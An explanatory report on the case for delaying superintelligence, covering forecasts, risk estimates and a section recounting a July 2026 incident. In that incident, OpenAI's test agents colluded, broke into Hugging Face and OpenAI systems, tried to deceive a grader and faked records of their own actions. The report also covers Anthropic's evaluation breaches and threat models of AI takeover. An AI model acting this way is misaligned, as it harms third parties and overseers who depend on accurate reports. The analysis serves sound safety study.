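# Delaying Artificial Superintelligence: The Case for Waiting and the Evidence That It Would Reduce Catastrophic Risk

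## The argument for delay and its terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be AI substantially better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies aim to, and many researchers, politicians and industry insiders want to delay it. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A year later Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said as a private citizen that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

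Both demands rest on the claim that superintelligence is dangerous and on a second, often unstated claim that waiting would reduce the danger. The second does not follow from the first, because a technology can be extremely dangerous today and no safer in three years, or it can end up in worse hands in the meantime.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. Most writers expect it before superintelligence. Forecasters need a definition they can check, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more strictly, as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

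Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists false information, concealed actions and resistance to shutdown among the possible effects. Mild cases have already occurred, such as when an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which nobody had designed it to do. According to the same report, it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse.

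Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People who want to limit AI favour this measure because training on that scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count. But it is an imperfect proxy for capability because better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce.

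Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which can then advance that research further. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. A very fast version of the process is usually called an "intelligence explosion."

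A delay is any measure that makes superintelligence arrive later. A *pause* halts some kind of AI development for a limited time or until set conditions are met. Christiano, for example, proposes pausing work on training algorithms until the companies can prevent theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. *Pacing*, or a slowdown, lets development continue at a deliberately limited rate. A *ban* is a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, either permanent or in force until lawmakers lift it. Writers don't always keep these terms separate. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post by Smith (2026), uses "pace the frontier" for both slowing and pausing. The distinction matters in practice because a pause restricts work that is going on now, while a ban on superintelligence forbids a product that does not exist and that somebody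 has to define in law.

### Four premises

The argument for delay runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody can yet make it reliably safe.
3. A failure could be irreversible.
4. People can turn extra time into extra safety.

So, the conclusion goes, people should delay it.

Forecasts of how soon superintelligence could arrive differ by decades and are discussed below. The state of safety is less disputed. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, not from code that developers write line by line, and no one can go into the trained model and give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue from the failure to solve easier problems: despite developers' best efforts, users can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden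 answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. This argument infers large failures from small ones, so its strength depends on how similar the two are.

But people with more hope for the companies' plans reach a similar conclusion about the evidence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Reed (2026) that the plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

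Developing superintelligence differs from most engineering because a failure could be irreversible. Engineers can learn from crashes and collapses because they survive them and remain in control. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute warned of a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". The Labour peer Hunt (2026) quotes this passage in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to support a prohibition.

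The claim that more time would make AI safer has the weakest support of the four. It appeals largely because there may otherwise be so little time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Wiblin that perhaps a year or less could separate the automation of AI research from uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. Companies that plan to use AI to solve the safety problem would have to do it in that time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic itself wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so that alignment research and social institutions can "keep up with the advance of the technology". All three are saying that too little time would be bad, but it does not follow that each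 added year would improve safety by a predictable amount, since a field can work on a hard problem for years without solving it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a delay would make things worse if the careful developers stopped and a careless one carried on. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that all developers would comply with the delay.

### Three routes to catastrophe

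*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the common division of AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks. The structural risk that matters most to the case for delay is instability between states.

**Misaligned systems.** During training, developers reward a model for behaviour they like. A sufficiently capable model could behave well whatever its aims are, because good behaviour leads to trust and deployment, so developers would learn very little about its aims from how it behaves. Once such a system controlled enough of the world, it could seize power and permanently set its own rewards. Cotra made this argument in 2022. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews it alongside a related argument from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal because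 a system cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off. Neither argument requires the system to be malicious. Scher and colleagues think an AI could cause human extinction deliberately, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include human survival.

**Instability between states.** Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate. An AI that could find submarines or disable command systems would erode that confidence, and a state that expected its rival to have such an AI soon would have a reason to strike before then. The risk of war can therefore rise before anyone builds superintelligence. Hunt adds that an arms race endangers its leaders too, since governments could lose control of military systems that increasingly rely on AI.

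**Misuse** occurs when a system does what its user asks and the user intends harm. Scher and colleagues give the examples of large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons, as well as surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression that could let a small group hold extreme power.

Writers who favour delay usually rank misalignment as the gravest of these. Scher and colleagues accept that a war or a pandemic could be an unprecedented catastrophe, but they think humanity could probably survive either. After a war, survivors could rebuild and governments could sign treaties, whereas nobody could correct the mistake if a misaligned superintelligence had permanently disempowered humanity. The ranking depends on the first serious failure being irreversible. Some forecasters doubt that, and expect smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

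Someone who rejects the ranking can still favour delay. A halt would also postpone the weapons and the means of oppression, so a person who worries only about war has some reason to support it.

### When it might arrive

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines date from November 2026. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than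 three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

One METR report influenced them most. After examining Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving on a composite of test scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), sets out the report's weak points. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR also attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called that figure a guess. It concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the specific evidence for this conclusion.

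Lifland and colleagues convert these numbers into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about 1 plus four fifths of the extra 0.9. Their earlier models had put the probability of reaching that pace by November 2026 below 4%. They then extrapolate in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent rate gives the second half of 2027, other simple methods give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share inputs. Several use METR's estimate, and others use self-reported productivity gains or Anthropic's own data on automation. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

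In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026) on 27 November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their main disagreement is over whether software improvements alone could sustain an explosion. AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, through many orders of magnitude, before the returns ran out. Erdil does not think the present evidence justifies much confidence in that, and he thinks it is too early to pause. Yet the two men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either one calls for a plan the world does not have.

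Others fall in between. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). In an earlier conversation with Patel, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI research would be fully automated around 2030 or 2031 and that AI would outperform all humans at their jobs around 2033.

Broader panels give much later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely it was that most panellists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median answer was 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2040. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, said 2047. These answers predate METR's report, and the panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress even then. The median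 expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The most useful recent figures come from the same panel's next round, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and asks about AI as the cause. The median expert's answers depended heavily on speed:

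| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the gap to fast progress leaving policy and society less time to adapt. This is a version of the fourth premise, put forward by people who were not campaigning for it. But the comparison does not measure what a delay would achieve. Progress in the slow world may be slow because the technology is hard for everyone, whereas in a delay some developers hold back from something that others might still be able to build.

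Christiano's estimate is far higher than the panel's. He puts the risk of an AI takeover closer to 10% than 1% over the next year alone, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. The panel's 10% covers the rest of the century and assumes rapid progress, so he and the panel disagree widely even though their percentages are similar.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. The median respondent gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions presupposed an existential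 threat. His complaint applies to some extent to surveys in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that different wordings produce substantially different answers, that enthusiasts for the field may be over-represented, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. All these numbers are best read as evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, and they are poor evidence for any particular percentage.

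### A test for any delay

Whatever the starting risk, a delay changes the odds in two ways. It gives the participants time to make their own system safer, and it gives everyone else time to get there first. For a delay of D years,

**total risk = L × u + (1 − L) × P**

where L is *leakage*, the chance that someone outside the delay builds superintelligence before it ends; u is the chance of catastrophe if an outsider builds it; and P is the *launch risk*, the chance of catastrophe if the participants build it after D years.

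The following example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Launch risk is 10% today and falls by a fifth each year, the delay lasts three years, and u is 20%, on the assumption that whoever ignores or evades a delay is also less careful. After three years, launch risk is 10% × 0.8³, or about 5.1%.

- With leakage of 2% a year, L is 1 − 0.98³, about 5.9%. Total risk is 0.059 × 20% + 0.941 × 5.1%, or about 6%. The delay has removed two fifths of the danger.
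- With leakage of 20% a year, L is 1 − 0.8³, about 49%. Total risk is 0.49 × 20% + 0.51 × 5.1%, or about 12%. Building at once would have been safer.

The break-even point is leakage of about 12% a year. Leakage depends heavily on lead time, which is how long the leading developer could pause before the next one caught up.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If safety research achieves nothing and launch risk stays at 10%, even the well-kept delay slightly raises the total risk, to 10.6%. If instead outsiders are no more dangerous than today's leaders (u is also 10%), the leaky delay still helps, and the total falls to 7.5%. In that case, leakage can reduce or eliminate the benefit of waiting but cannot make waiting harmful. Someone who opposes delay on grounds of risk must therefore believe either that more time would do little to improve safety or that outsiders are more dangerous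 than today's leaders and likely enough to launch first.

The formula covers only catastrophes caused by superintelligence and leaves out the other harms of waiting. A safe superintelligence might have saved some of the people who will die of ordinary causes during a delay, a loss that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A delay could therefore lower the total risk in the formula and still do more harm than good.

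## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down.

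### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems. Each problem gives the agent a piece of software with a specified flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs offer no way to retrieve the flag using the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

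The agents had no permission to discuss anything, but since May, agents in training had been leaving each other notes in a shared internal software repository. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant it was. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the repository unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

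On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed access to four accounts on four other public services. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

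The attack wound down partly by luck. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and outside investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

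Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it made the connection through its own investigation on 20 July and then notified Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI itself claimed to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. On either account, OpenAI found out days after the attack had ended.

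### What METR found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 26 August 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

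About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents wanted to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any problem. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to deceive the grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited information about the grader, or access to it, as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw, so they could have passed by submitting their flags.

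The agents organised themselves, though imperfectly. They divided up the work, assigned each other jobs, and adopted rules for claiming or vetoing an action. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run.

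The agents also often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

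About 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of the agent's own actions. The examples METR found were small tests meant to fool the automated grader. METR saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motive. Each transcript ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to point out that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule that out.

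OpenAI had agreed to seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Extrapolating from what happened in July to a catastrophe requires an answer to that last question.

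### OpenAI's explanation and Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI blames the incident on both its training and its safeguards. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have been accessing and communicated with each other without authorisation. The training rewarded some of the probing. The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible.

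The tests lacked protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. When OpenAI repeated the benchmark with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This test favors the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind and the next one may look different.

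OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model reached a live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm, but two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until it contacted them. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

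The Anthropic incidents are milder in kind as well as in scale. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. By Anthropic's account, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked Hugging Face after writing that it was off limits. The Anthropic cases are therefore good evidence of careless testing but weaker evidence of misalignment.

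### The argument for delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the July attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He worries about a group of agents with the same misalignment but greater capability. Because AI progress is accelerating, he thinks that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants companies to pace their development, and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

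In July, hundreds of agents knowingly left their task, attacked a third party and persuaded one another to continue. The investigators have the transcripts, and OpenAI does not dispute the main facts. Extrapolating from this misaligned conduct to a catastrophe requires several further assumptions.

For agents to control the internet through a persistent botnet, their capability would have to keep growing quickly. METR's later report of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence of such growth, but it rests on test scores, and nobody has shown how those translate into that kind of control. The agents would also have to survive attempts to remove them, and in July they showed little ability to do so at Hugging Face. When the company revoked their access, one agent decided to wait until service recovered and another posted a notice that its credential no longer worked. The model behind them also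 ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending their runs, whereas a persistent botnet would have to survive such a shutdown.

It is also unclear whether the July agents would have been willing to do great harm. They were trying to pass a test, and wrecking Hugging Face would not have helped. One refrained from rebooting or deleting the company's servers on ethical grounds, though it continued the intrusion. Amodei's scenario does not require malice, since agents might seize computers simply because computers are useful for their task. But METR did not get to investigate whether these agents would have accepted damage on that scale.

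So the incident strongly supports the premise that developers cannot yet make capable systems reliably safe. It supports the 6-to-12-month forecast much less.

### Other readings

California's lawsuit treats the attack as a failure of containment. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If containment was the only problem, the remedy is better sandboxes and monitors, which companies can build without delaying superintelligence. OpenAI's hundredfold figure supports this reading.

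But a sandbox only limits what an agent can reach, without changing what it tries to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Containment also becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws nobody knew about, which is how the July agents got out.

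The state also blames OpenAI's culture, which it says puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This matters to the case for delay because if the fault lies with one company, courts can deal with it, and there is no reason to slow the others. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions. The tendency seems to be common to the industry, though nobody has disclosed an attack on the scale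 of July's by another company's agents.

A more optimistic reading is that developers can learn from small failures before they cause much harm. OpenAI learned a good deal from an incident that did modest damage, and it improved its safeguards without needing a treaty or a ban. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in training and tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken.

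Learning from accidents works only while the accidents stay small and someone notices them, and the weeks before the attack are less encouraging on this point. In late May, OpenAI missed a chance to learn from an incident that did little harm, and its fix in early July held for about a day after the tests resumed. Anthropic found its own incidents, the earliest from April, only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the METR and Redwood investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

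Learning from the incident also took time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported significant cost and delay to its research. This small delay made specific repairs possible. It is a good argument for stopping after a serious incident until the developer understands and fixes the cause, but it cannot be used to estimate how much a second or a tenth year of waiting would add.

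Sceptics can also argue that the attack tells us little about superintelligence. The agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, got in each other's way and never found a general method of fooling the grader. They had no evident goal beyond the test. Some sacrificed their own runs, which fits poorly with the prediction that capable systems will try to preserve themselves, though many of those agents had already concluded that their run would probably fail.

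All of that is fair, and the incident cannot show what a superintelligence would want. It is more relevant to how companies hope to control one. Several plan to have AI systems do much of the safety work, including monitoring other AI systems. In July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate adopted one another's goals, and almost none considered reporting the others. The model that METR used to review them then tended to side with them. These are weaknesses in the plan itself, and they appeared in systems well short of superintelligence.

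Whether a delay would remove the danger depends on who takes part. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and people could then use them to carry out such attacks on purpose. A pause at one or two companies would not prevent that. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Amodei. In a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". That approach can work only if defenders fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them.

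## Security flaws found faster than they are fixed

AI currently finds software flaws faster than defenders fix them. If attackers can use a new capability before defenders adapt to it, that is a reason to delay the capability. Computer security is the best field for testing this argument because companies in it publish counts of flaws found, fixed and exploited.

Attackers already use AI to carry out attacks as well as for advice. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also lists attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools. Booz Allen is a consultancy that benefits if the threat looks large, but other sources also describe AI-run intrusions.

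### The counts and their gaps

Most publicly known flaws get a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counts 93,450 new entries from January to 9 November 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and said that VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The two totals probably follow different counting rules, since otherwise the catalogue would have grown at about three times its average rate for a week.

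The number of catalogued flaws is a poor measure of danger, because a trivial bug counts as much as a critical one and many of the flaws had been in the software for years before anyone reported them. A rising count can even mean that software is getting safer, as long as someone fixes the flaws.

Clubic also reported that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, that share now means about 1,400 flaws under attack in 2026, up from fewer than 700 the year before. The share covers only attacks that somebody has noticed. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers, and guesses that criminals have little need for new flaws while years-old ones still make them money. If that is right, attackers have barely used the newly found flaws and could still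 turn to them.

The best-documented backlog is Anthropic's. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck went through the ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked 15 more as fixed.

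Anthropic (2026) publishes a more favourable count on its own dashboard.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reports to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Fixes that maintainers released | 629 |
| Entries with the status "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the last two rows by noting that the 629 include fixes from maintainers who may not have replied to Anthropic's report. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and quietly fixed. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

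But the backlog includes unconfirmed reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, he rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because so many were arriving.

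Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have released only about 90 fixes a month since April. At that rate, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take about four years. This estimate is crude because many reports were only weeks old and some are false alarms. But it also leaves out the candidates that Anthropic has yet to report, and a released fix protects only people who install it.

Fixes lag because people can't review and repair flaws as fast as language models find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By October, the company had enough staff and contractors to review only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. Extra time would have a more predictable effect here than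 in alignment, since maintainers generally know how to repair these flaws and mostly lack the time. But delaying superintelligence would not stop today's models from adding to the backlog.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Maintainers can patch a programming error. When the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm, have restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

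Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public from the encryption flaws their models found. Three days before the companies said so, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true if the danger is serious but not immediate, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is while the algorithms remain secret.

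Both companies now plan to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Critical systems are due to finish sooner. The companies are hurrying because the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography rest on different mathematics, which does not share the new weaknesses. They also point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so keeping a discovery secret protects people only until someone else makes it. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, an attacker could store messages today and read them later, and a later switch would not protect the stored messages.

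The secrecy was a change from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world was already replacing its old methods. He made an exception for the possibility that AI breaks the new methods too, which the HAWK result is a reason to take seriously.

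A delay that began after the discovery would give the rest of the internet more time to switch, but one that began before it would have left the weaknesses in place, with nobody warned, until someone else found them. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in agreeing, and the view doesn't address how much longer adversaries would need if that research slowed.

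### The defenders' window

The *defenders' window* is the time between the first closed model with a capability and the first freely downloadable model with the same capability. The developer decides who can use the capability until the downloadable model is released, after which anyone can use it and nobody can withdraw access. The phrase appears in an open letter that AI companies and others signed in August 2026, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

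In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on how the strongest downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored on Epoch's cyber index. The lag is longer than the four months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for open models in general. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag may be shrinking, though the two groups use different tests and their ranges overlap.

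A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

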